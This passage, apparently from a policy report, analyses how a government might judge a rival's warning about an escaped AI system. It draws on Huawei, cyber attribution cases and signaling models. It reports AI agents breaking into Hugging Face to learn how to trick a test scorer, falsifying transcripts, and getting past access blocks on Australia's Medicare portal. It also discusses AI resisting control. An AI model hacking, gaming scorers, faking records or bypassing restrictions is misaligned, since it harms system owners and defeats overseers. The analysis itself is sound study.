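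The United States had warned Britain that relying on Huawei was dangerous, and then made it more dangerous. Britain still had to account for the new danger, because a network without spare parts fails regardless of who caused the shortage. But it would be wrong to conclude that Britain's change of mind confirmed the original warning, since most of the new evidence from those six months was about US actions.

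B could face a similar situation. If A's export controls had forced B's companies to replace well-tested chips and software with hurried substitutes, B's data centers might be easier for an escaped AI system to enter. A's warning about those data centers could then be correct partly because of A's own export controls.

By 2020, American officials were evidently using sanctions to weaken Huawei itself. The United States could have protected its own networks by keeping Huawei's equipment out of them, but the sanctions also stopped a factory in Taiwan from making chips for phones that Huawei sold in China. Some officials may have thought weakening the company was the only way to protect allies who kept buying from it, so the sanctions don't prove that the security concern was a pretext.

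### When a security claim becomes a bargaining chip

A year earlier, President Trump had made the American warning harder to believe. On May 16, 2019, his administration put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it without a license. A week later, he called Huawei "very dangerous" and said it could be included "in some form or some part" of a trade deal with China, according to The Japan Times (2019). The BBC's *Trump says Huawei could be part of trade deal* notes that Beijing was already accusing the United States of "bullying" the company.

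Trump made similar remarks at other times. In December 2018, after Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at American request, he said he might intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal. In June 2019, after meeting Xi in Japan, he said American companies could sell to Huawei again.

Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, and Mark Warner, both members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained to the administration that concerns "that we are not sincere" were undermining its message to allies (Rubio and Warner, 2019). They wrote that Europeans feared Washington would soften its position to gain leverage in the trade talks. There was a precedent for this. In June 2018 the administration had reversed a seven-year ban on ZTE at Xi's urging, against the advice of the Commerce Department's leaders.

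An ally could reason that a government convinced that Huawei equipment would let China into its networks wouldn't offer to allow that equipment as part of a deal. Such an offer is more likely from a government that had exaggerated the danger, so it lowers the odds that the warning is sincere. But Trump could have eased the sanctions on Huawei while keeping its equipment out of American networks, and a deal of that kind would be consistent with fully believing the security warning. Allies couldn't tell from his remarks which kind of deal he meant.

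The president's willingness to bargain is also weak evidence of what the NSA believed. Its fears dated from years before his trade talks, and the British findings didn't depend on him. The trade agreement he signed with China in January 2020 did not settle the Huawei dispute, and his administration tightened the sanctions four months later.

Bargaining over an emergency AI warning would be more revealing than bargaining over telephone equipment, because a government can accept some risk from equipment for the sake of trade. If A offered to withdraw its suspension request in return for lower tariffs, B could reasonably conclude that A didn't believe an uncontrolled AI system was spreading, since tariffs would do nothing to stop it. A sincere sender should keep the warning separate from every other dispute, even if its president sees a chance to gain something.

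### The restrictions in 2026

The United States has gone furthest. In addition to the sanctions on Huawei's supplies, its communications regulator stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale in November 2022. The British government made the 2027 deadline legally binding in October 2022.

The European Union has mostly left the decision to its members. In June 2023, the European Commission said that restrictions on Huawei and ZTE were justified, but only ten of the 27 member countries had imposed any. In 2024, Germany's operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace Chinese management software elsewhere in the networks by the end of 2029. In January 2026, the Commission proposed requiring mobile networks throughout the EU to remove high-risk suppliers. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament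 and the member governments.

These allies heard much the same American warning, yet their deadlines are years apart. They differed in how much Huawei equipment they had, how much they traded with China and how much they feared American displeasure. A receiver's own interests also affect its judgment. A European minister facing a large bill for replacing antennas had a motive to find the warning unconvincing, just as Washington had a motive to make it.

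### Sincere, partly right and profitable

American intelligence agencies, at least, seem to have believed the warning about Huawei. They were right that Huawei's equipment was risky and that Beijing had the legal power to misuse it, but nobody has publicly proved the more serious suggestion that Huawei had installed backdoors for the state. The warning also served American interests throughout. Judging whether it was sincere, whether it was accurate and whether it served American interests required different evidence, and an official who had settled one of these questions would still have known little about the other two.

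The sender's interest justified some caution. Britain inspected Huawei's code, which gave it evidence from people who didn't share that interest. It could also agree that Huawei was risky and still set a cap of 35 percent, because the warning didn't establish that a total ban was the best response.

But Britain had time that B would not have. The inspectors had been at work for more than nine years when the government set the cap. Operators had three years to comply, and later more than seven to remove the equipment. When circumstances changed, the government could reverse its decision within six months, before most of the 5G network existed. A receiver with a few hours to decide on a suspension can't set up an evaluation center, and if an escaped system spreads while it deliberates, it may not get a second decision.

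B would have to prepare the equivalent in advance. It could train and clear a team of inspectors, keep records of which software should be running at each site, and practice isolating part of a data center. The British case also suggests testing those records by checking whether B's engineers can match the programs on their machines to code they have examined. If they can't, they will struggle to recognize a program that doesn't belong, whoever warns them about it.

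## Who caused the incident: how uncertain attribution feeds suspicion

If B's engineers find a program that doesn't belong on their machines, B's leaders will want to know who put it there. Attribution, or establishing who or what caused an incident, can take months or years, but B has 72 hours. A may also hold most of the evidence.

Suppose the program is an unfamiliar AI system. B has four main explanations to consider.

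| Explanation | Evidence B would expect | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| B's own system failed | Strange activity at one of B's labs before anything happened elsewhere, and files that match a model developed there | B's developers, who may not have told their government |
| A's system escaped and spread | Records of the escape at one of A's labs, and files that match a model developed there | A's developers, and perhaps A's government |
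| A third party attacked | Tools or rented machines known from earlier attacks, and the attackers' messages to each other | The third party, and any company or spy agency that was watching it |
| A staged the incident | Orders and plans, and signs that someone had access to B's machines before the system appeared | A's spy agencies, though B may have traces of the access |

These explanations can overlap. A criminal group might steal a model from one of A's labs and then lose control of it in B's data centers. The group might also be working for a government that wants to hide its role. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes a way to estimate how likely states are to delegate attacks like this, to correct methods that rely mostly on technical evidence.

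B can test the first explanation by comparing the system's files with models from its own labs. A match would suggest that the system came from B, although a thief could have copied the model and planted it. If the files match a model that anyone can download, B learns almost nothing about who was running it. B would probably need A's help to recognize one of A's unreleased models. Even with that help, B couldn't tell an accident from an attack by looking at the files on its machines, because both would leave the same ones. The records that could distinguish them would be at A's lab.

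### From technical traces to a political judgment

People often think of attribution as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), reject this view. They describe a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels. (Buchanan is the scholar who later applied the security dilemma to hacking.)

At the tactical level, investigators work out how the attackers got in and what they did. At the operational level, they combine this evidence with other information to judge what kind of attacker had the skill and the interest. At the strategic level, political leaders decide whom to hold responsible and how to respond. Their decision depends partly on the political stakes, which is why Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it."

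Leaders therefore have some freedom to choose how much certainty they need. B's leaders might want overwhelming proof before blaming one of their own companies, but accept much weaker evidence for blaming A.

AI agents also make attribution harder. Investigators normally try to trace an attack to a machine, then to the person who used it, and finally to the organization behind that person. If an AI agent attacks on its own initiative, no person decided to attack. B could correctly identify the machine and the company that owned it, and still be wrong to infer that anyone meant B harm.

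B might hold A responsible anyway. According to *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, states are usually accountable for actions from within their borders, with some important and controversial exceptions. So A has a legal as well as a political reason to keep quiet about an accident at one of its companies.

Public accusations need the same caution. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out that the decision to accuse someone publicly depends on the political stakes and can be strategic or even deceitful. Companies and other private investigators produce much of the technical evidence, but they don't always have a reason to publish their conclusions. So B can't take the lack of a public accusation as proof that A is innocent.

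### Planted traces at the 2018 Winter Olympics

A false flag is an operation made to look like someone else's work. On February 9, 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took down the Wi-Fi and the official website, and some visitors couldn't print their tickets. Staff restored the main systems by the next morning.

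Parts of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group tied to North Korea. According to an article in E-International Relations, analysts first suspected North Korea because of technical clues and political motive. Other researchers saw similarities to Chinese groups.

In March, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported on a hidden record that programming tools leave in the files they produce. In one of the malware's files, this record exactly matched the one in a Lazarus program, which had looked like the best evidence against North Korea. But the rest of the file didn't fit the tools that the record described. Someone had copied the record from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators, though Kaspersky didn't prove who.

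By then, American officials had told The Washington Post anonymously that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia had a motive, because its athletes couldn't compete under their own flag after a doping scandal. E-International Relations credits the high confidence of this attribution to FBI intelligence that the public could not see. The United States did not charge Russian officers until October 2020, 32 months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility.

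B should therefore ask how easily someone could have copied any clue that points to one country. But B might then dismiss whatever evidence it dislikes as planted. Kaspersky's method avoids both trusting a forged clue and dismissing a real one, because investigators can check whether the clue agrees with everything else in the file. In this case, that took them about a month.

### The Hugging Face attack

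On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The system's agents had taken credentials and gained access to a limited set of internal data.

Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, separating the real damage from decoy activity. But it did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested that someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a downloadable model that had none. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents came from a test inside OpenAI.

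In Rid and Buchanan's terms, AI made the tactical work much faster, but Hugging Face still could not answer the strategic question of who was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (July 20, 2026) reported that the company had not publicly attributed the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
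| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | AI agents, with an unknown model and operator |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | No change |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI revealed unexpected behavior by its agents, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | No change |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the likely source | No change |
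| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | OpenAI's models, by accident |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside researchers published separate reports | A detailed account, with some disagreement about motive |

OpenAI's August technical report explains how OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two clues together were stronger evidence than either would have been alone.

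The agents' motive took longer to establish. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's report of the same day still described an attempt to find the solutions. Six weeks after the attack, two groups with access to the agents' recorded reasoning still disagreed in part about why it had happened.

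In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that AI agents had falsified small parts of more than 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers examined. An AI system can plant misleading evidence without instructions from anyone, but investigators who find such evidence usually assume that a person planted it.

The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. OpenAI decided which dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. These terms are reasonable for a first investigation, but a rival government would probably want more independence.

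According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators in a thorough inquiry should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. If the escaped system in B's data centers came from one of A's labs, B's investigators would be asking A for access to one of its most valuable secrets.

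### What a rival would have concluded

Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese state laboratory instead. Its investigators would have found a skilled, coordinated attack that used previously unknown software flaws, along with the name of a server at a leading American AI company. They would probably have concluded that the United States was attacking them, correctly identifying where the attack came from but mistaking the intent behind it.

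If Beijing had complained on July 17, Washington could have honestly denied responsibility, since even OpenAI did not yet know that its models had caused the incident. Once OpenAI admitted this four days later, the denial would have looked like a lie. OpenAI's question about its own data, sent the day after the victim's disclosure, could also have looked like an attempt to find out how much the victim knew.

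OpenAI's later report would have raised more doubts. Around May 26, one of its teams noticed agents going online when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test of hacking skills, but they advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as warnings that the company missed, but a rival could conclude that OpenAI had let the attack happen.

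The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, which is fairly good evidence that the incident was an accident. A rival government determined to believe in a deliberate attack could answer that OpenAI had damaged its own systems as a cover. Transcripts of the agents' reasoning would be better evidence, if the rival believed them.

An incident channel might have shortened the confusion but would not have prevented it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. On July 16, nobody could have said with any confidence which of the two the Hugging Face attack was.

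### The Australian Medicare breach

When an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, the government learned of the incident and its explanation at the same time. On June 18, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when the portal blocked its access to some information. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the agent got past the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had seen patient records.

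Australia's own systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on September 10, which was 84 days after the breach. The agency that runs the portal then took five days to report it to Australia's cybersecurity authorities. Emails and texts also show delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

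On September 24, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public and complained about the delay. He warned that the agent might have affected three other health-related websites (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later said that the agent's use of those sites appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). He described the impact of the whole incident as "relatively minor."

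Australia is an American ally, and its leaders criticized OpenAI without accusing Washington of spying. A rival that had found the intruder on its own in July would have seen an American program reading non-public files on a government server. If the rival later learned that OpenAI had known since August and said nothing until September, it could easily have taken the silence as a sign of guilt. The delay is poor evidence of intent, because companies also delay for ordinary reasons, such as checking the facts or consulting lawyers.

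### Accusations between Washington and Beijing

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign in which hackers used its Claude model. It said it had high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

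China's foreign ministry responded that it was not familiar with the details and that China opposed hacking. Some security researchers criticized Anthropic for publishing little of the technical evidence that outsiders would need to check its conclusion. The hackers had used accounts on Anthropic's own service, so the company had information that few others could see. It had also publicly urged Washington to restrict China's access to chips, which gave Beijing a reason to question its motives. The accusation could still be true. The announcement embarrassed Anthropic because its product had helped spies, though it also advertised Claude's capabilities.

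After that announcement, the victim of an AI-run attack had good reason to suspect a government was behind it. The Hugging Face attack eight months later looked similar from the outside, but no government had ordered it.

In May 2023, Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies accused a Chinese state group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, of breaking into critical infrastructure. American officials later said the group was preparing to disrupt that infrastructure in a future conflict. In three reports in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that American agencies and companies had invented the Volt Typhoon story. In the first report, the center attributed the activity to an ordinary criminal group and said the Americans wanted bigger budgets and contracts.

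In its third report, the Chinese center accused the United States of running false flag operations. It cited Marble, a CIA tool whose code WikiLeaks published in 2017. Marble disguises text inside malware, and its code included samples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. The leak is good evidence that the CIA wanted to hide its authorship of malware, and the tool might have helped it imitate other countries' hackers. But the center did not show that anyone had used Marble to fake the Volt Typhoon attacks.

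Beijing may not believe its public claim that the intrusions were fabricated. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had met American officials in Geneva the previous December and linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans took this as an indirect admission. The account comes from the American side, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the claim was at least partly tactical.

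An emergency AI warning from Washington would go to Beijing, which has publicly accused American agencies of inventing an attack. Even if some Chinese officials knew the charge was false, they would find it hard to explain why this warning was different. Washington would have a similar problem with a Chinese warning, because it thinks Beijing has lied about Volt Typhoon for years.

### Why the uncertainty works against the sender

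A warning is most useful early, but that is also when its sender has the most trouble explaining how it learned of the danger. If A describes an escaped system that B's own engineers haven't noticed, B will wonder whether A put it there. If A waits until B has found the system, B will ask why A kept quiet, as Australia asked OpenAI. An honest A should still warn B early, because the system will keep spreading while A waits.

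A's best evidence may come from a source it can't reveal. In 2014, hackers broke into the film company Sony Pictures, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Many security experts thought the published evidence was too thin. The New York Times later reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which helped explain the government's confidence. Washington could not have published that evidence without revealing the intrusion. A would have the same problem if it learned about the escaped system by breaking into B's network, as in the cybersecurity dilemma.

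A might also mislead B about the cause to avoid blame. If the system escaped from one of A's labs, A may owe other countries an apology or compensation, and its AI companies may face new restrictions. A could leave the system's origin out of the warning or suggest that a third party was responsible. The danger in B's data centers could still be real, but if B discovered that A's account of the cause was false before it confirmed the danger, it might reject the rest of the warning.

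A could instead admit at the start that the system was its own. The admission would hurt A, so a government that only wanted B's data centers off would have some reason to avoid it. OpenAI made a similar admission one day after it found the evidence, and Hugging Face kept working with OpenAI. But a government that had planted the system would also want B to think it had escaped by accident. The admission is therefore good evidence that A isn't shifting the blame, but weaker evidence that A didn't intend the incident.

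A's admission would be more persuasive with evidence that B can check against its own records, as the two companies did with the stolen credentials. Such evidence would help establish where the system came from. To show that the escape was an accident, A would need to share its lab's internal records, including those showing what its staff knew beforehand. Those records could be as embarrassing as OpenAI's were, and A's government might not have them when it sends the warning.

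### Acting before the cause is known

B can reply to much of this by setting aside the question of blame, because people can respond to an attack before they know who caused it. Hugging Face had closed the flaws that the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed the police by July 16, four days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

Gruetzemacher likewise argues that the response to a loss of control should work even if governments are bad at verifying what happened. Some systems could spread faster than officials can make decisions, so a government that waited for attribution would act too late.

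This reply is strongest when B has found something on its own machines. Isolating a machine that runs an unexplained AI system makes sense under all four explanations, including the one in which A planted the system. Hugging Face was in this position. It detected the attack itself and repaired its systems without anyone asking it to switch them off.

A request to suspend whole data centers is different if B has found nothing. Under the first three explanations, the suspension might contain a real system that B has missed. If A invented the incident, the suspension is the damage A wants, and B would be inflicting it on itself. B therefore has to judge whether an escaped system is likely to be there before it decides, but it can leave the question of whose system it was until later.

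The cause also affects which measures will work. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, which should stop once someone breaks the connections between the systems involved, from cases in which an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic cutoffs that operators can quickly reset, and for an AI that resists, measures that escalate as it adapts. If B mistakes deliberate resistance for an accident, it may switch its data centers back on too soon.

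B may also need to know the source to keep the system from coming back. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines, but only OpenAI could shut down the model behind them. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with that family of models by July 23, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. If A's lab made a similar mistake, B could clean every machine during the 72 hours and find the system back on them the following week. B would then have to decide whether A had been careless or had lied.

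## When suspicion is reasonable and when it is paranoid

B's leaders can make a sensible decision about A's warning without being certain that A is honest, as long as they have a rough idea of how likely the warning is to be true and how much harm would come from believing a false warning or dismissing a true one. A simple model shows how these fit together, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of real probabilities.

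### A model of B's decision

Let *p* be the chance of a real emergency, as B would have judged it before A's message arrived. Let *q* be the chance that A sends the warning if the emergency is real, and *f* the chance that A sends the same warning if it isn't. After receiving the warning, B's belief that the emergency is real should be:

*h* = *pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction is the chance of a true warning, and the bottom is the chance of any warning. Because *f* covers honest mistakes as well as lies, a government with careless analysts can have a high *f* without lying.

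The decision also depends on three costs, all in the same unit. *C* is the cost of the shutdown itself. *V* is B's extra loss if the warning is false, for example because A attacks during the outage. *D* is the damage that complying would prevent if the warning is true. If B complies, it can expect to lose *C* + (1 − *h*) × *V*. If it refuses, it can expect to lose *h* × *D*. Complying is therefore better if:

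*h* > (*C* + *V*) ÷ (*D* + *V*)

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.9, *C* is 1, *V* is 4 and *D* is 20. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 24, or about 0.21, so B should comply if it thinks the warning is more than 21 percent likely to be true.

An opportunistic A would gain from the shutdown even if the warning were true. B would then lose *V* whether or not the warning was true, so the threshold would rise to (*C* + *V*) ÷ *D*, or 0.25.

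| Chance of a false warning (*f*) | B's belief (*h*) | Best choice if A gains only from a false warning | Best choice if A also gains from a true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | Comply | Comply |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | Comply | Break-even |
| 0.38 | 0.21 | Break-even | Refuse |
| 0.45 | 0.18 | Refuse | Refuse |

If *f* is between 0.30 and 0.38, A's opportunism alone changes the answer. Mixed motives like those behind the Huawei warning can therefore justify a refusal, but only in this fairly narrow range.

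B can also be right to act on a warning it thinks is probably false. At an *f* of 0.30, B believes there is a three in four chance that no system has escaped, but complying is still the better choice if A gains only from a false warning.

The threshold depends on how much of *f* comes from lies rather than honest mistakes. If A is honestly mistaken, it has no attack planned, so B might lose only *C* by believing the warning. If all of A's false warnings were honest mistakes, the threshold would fall to 1 ÷ 20, and B should comply even at an *f* of 0.45. B therefore has to judge how reliable A's analysts are, as well as the motives in Kydd's model.

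B can also refuse a sender it trusts, because escapes are rare. If *p* is 0.01 instead of 0.1, an *f* of 0.05 gives a belief of only 0.15, which is below the threshold.

The model is easy to abuse by exaggerating *D*. If A persuades B that the damage would be 200 instead of 20, the threshold drops to about 0.02, and B should comply at any value of *f*. A liar will therefore describe the danger as enormous, so B should make its own estimate of the damage.

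The model also leaves out B's option of searching first and how B's decision would affect later warnings. Officials would struggle to compare lost computing time and a possible catastrophe on the same scale. But they have to weigh them anyway, and with the model they can at least see which assumptions they disagree about.

### What A can convey with words

Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without expense or penalty, so a dishonest speaker could make it as easily as an honest one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such statements can convey. In its model, a sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

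Suppose that danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and that B wants to shut down a matching percentage of its data centers. A wants B to shut down ten percentage points more than that. If B believed A's numbers, A would report 50 when the danger was 40. B would learn to subtract ten, A would add more, and soon B could no longer infer the exact danger from A's reports.

A can still credibly send one of two vaguer messages, "below 30" or "above 30." B shuts down 15 percent in response to the first and 65 percent in response to the second, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, A wants B to shut down 40 percent, which is halfway between the two responses, so A doesn't care which message it sends. A prefers the first response when the danger is lower and the second when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. But if A wanted B to shut down 25 percentage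 points more than B wanted to, B could learn nothing from A's messages.

Crawford and Sobel found that messages convey more when the two sides' preferences are more alike. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, and nothing if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A and B are between these extremes, because both want the escaped system gone but each wants to be ahead in AI. B can therefore learn something from a warning alone, particularly if B thinks A fears the system more than it wants the lead. The example also suggests that B should trust A more when A calls an incident minor than when A calls one grave.

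*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. Logs that A could have forged are close to cheap talk, unlike a file's digital fingerprint, which B can use to search for the file. When a sender can't lie, the receiver has reason to treat silence as a bad sign, since a sender with good evidence would normally show it. B should be more cautious about reading A's silence that way, because an honest A might be protecting a source.

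### What A can convey with costly acts

A costly signal is a step, like Gorbachev's troop cuts, that a dishonest sender would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs by incurring them in advance, as when they mobilize troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that they would be punished for breaking, usually by people at home.

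A could make its warning more credible by giving B computing power before asking for the shutdown, or by publicly promising to compensate B if the warning turned out to be false. But a public promise would reveal the warning, and B's leaders may find it harder to act on a public warning than a private one. A could instead deposit the compensation with a country that both governments trust, and the two governments could agree on who decides whether B gets it.

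In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He acknowledges that this doesn't match every real case and calls the mismatch a puzzle. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a reason to expect some bluffing. Mobilizing troops is expensive, but it also improves a state's chances in a war, and bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. B should therefore be wary of expensive steps that would also help A exploit the shutdown. For example, if A put its military hackers on alert and said they were ready to help, the alert would also prepare A for an attack.

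A costly signal can still lower *f* substantially. Suppose *f* is 0.45, with 0.05 from honest mistakes and 0.40 from lies. A sender that believes its own warning agrees to a costly step 80 percent of the time, and a liar 20 percent. The chance of a true warning accompanied by the step is then 0.72, and the chance of a false one is 0.12. If A takes the step, B's belief rises from 0.18 to 0.40, well above the threshold. Requiring the step reduces the chance of a lie from 0.40 to 0.08, but the chance of an honest mistake only from 0.05 to 0.04.

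### Four features of a request

B can also look at what A asks for. A request could be more believable if it has a narrow scope and a short duration, if A suspends its own systems to match, and if B can check the evidence alone.

A narrow request reduces what B could lose. Suppose A asks B to close only a quarter of the data centers, so that *C* and *V* both fall by three quarters. If all the copies are in those buildings, complying prevents as much damage as before. The threshold falls to 0.06, and B should comply even at an *f* of 0.45. But if closing those buildings prevents only a quarter of the damage, the threshold returns to 0.21.

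A narrow request helps A's case only if A can explain why those particular sites matter. A liar also gains less from a narrow request, unless the liar wants only one site, such as the one running B's most advanced training. B should check whether the sites on A's list have anything in common besides the alleged infection.

Shortening the shutdown may help B only slightly. Cutting it from 72 hours to 24 might reduce *C* by two thirds, but an attacker may need only a few hours, and A would learn almost at once how B shuts down its sites. If *V* stays at 4, the threshold falls only from 0.21 to 0.18. If A is lying, it can also ask for one day and then another. An agreed end time would protect B better if A had to produce new evidence for any extension.

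The matching suspension is a better signal because A has to give up the use of its own data centers. It also prevents A from pulling ahead while B's data centers are off, though A could still attack or watch B. But B can't easily verify that A has switched anything off. An honest A might also refuse because it needs its data centers to study the escaped system, so B shouldn't treat a refusal as proof of a trick.

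Evidence that B can check alone is the most valuable of the four, because B can use it to catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Suppose B searches for the file that A described, with an 80 percent chance of finding it if the system is there and a 2 percent chance of a false match if it isn't.

| B's belief before the search | After finding the file | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (distrusted sender) | 0.90 | 0.04 |
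| 0.67 (trusted sender) | 0.99 | 0.29 |

If B's search succeeds, A's reputation is almost irrelevant. If it fails, B should comply if it trusted A, because its belief is still above the 0.21 threshold, and refuse if it distrusted A. To make that choice, B must have estimated A's reliability before the search. The figures also depend on how well B can search, since finding nothing is weaker evidence when a system hides well.

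### Whether a follower can afford to pause

One objection to a matching suspension is that it hurts the leading state less than the follower. If A is a year ahead and both governments switch everything off for three days, A is still a year ahead when the data centers restart. That suits A, which wants to keep the ranking as it is, better than B, which wants to change it. A might therefore suspend willingly even if its warning were a lie, in which case B learns little about A's honesty from the suspension.

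*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. The follower's objection would apply even if both sides kept their word.

American export controls give China some grounds for the objection, since they make lost computing time harder to replace. Washington kept the controls out of its September proposal for the incident channel, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

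Scher and Thiergart write that international cooperation may not be necessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very good security preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that the United States will want cooperation mainly when its lead is in doubt.

The objection is strong against a year-long pause or an open-ended series of short ones, but much weaker against a single 72-hour suspension. The two sides would also disagree about what counts as an equal sacrifice. If A has a million chips and B has 200,000, A loses 72 million chip-hours during the suspension and B loses 14.4 million. A could claim to have matched B's loss after only 14.4 hours.

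Instead of refusing, B could ask A to stay off for longer or to lend it computing power afterward. If A rejected every such arrangement, that would be evidence that it cared about the ranking, though A might reasonably worry that B was exaggerating its losses.

### When proof helps an attacker

B can search its own machines without telling A anything. But if A wants proof that B has searched them or switched them off, the proof may show A how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

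In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating risky. It must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if:

least openness that deters cheating ≤ greatest openness that is safe for the monitored state

In the model, if the monitored state could let inspectors see everything without risk, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

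Iraq is the most relevant case because its government looked guilty when it had little to hide. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors who searched it thoroughly would have learned how to get past his guards. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime.

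Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself about Iraq's weapons and would not have gone to war in 2003. The recordings of Saddam's meetings are good evidence that he feared the inspections because of this trade-off. The claim about the war is less certain, because some American officials wanted him gone regardless of what inspectors found. If B refuses to prove compliance when the proof would also expose its defenses, A has only weak evidence of B's guilt.

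Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities anywhere and at any time. It later decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. For the two countries' 1987 treaty, the Americans designed a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

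The trade-off is worse when a restricted item looks like something harmless or sits beside other secrets. Data centers have both problems. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. A single building in B might hold medical records, military software and a company's most valuable model.

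### Verification methods that give less away

To confirm a suspension, A needs to know only that the machines are off. The best method would show only that, like the sensor at the missile factory.

| Method | What it could show A | What else it could reveal | Could A and B use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether a site is off | The building's layout, security and routines | Yes, if B lets them in |
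| Sensors that measure power | Whether chips are drawing power | When and in what order B's sites shut down | Not reliably |
| A sealed record of network traffic | Whether later accounts of a site's work match its traffic | Little, until B explains the traffic | Not yet |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where chips are, but not whether they are off | A general location | Not reliably |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether officials secretly exempted a site | Other secrets that staff know | Partly |

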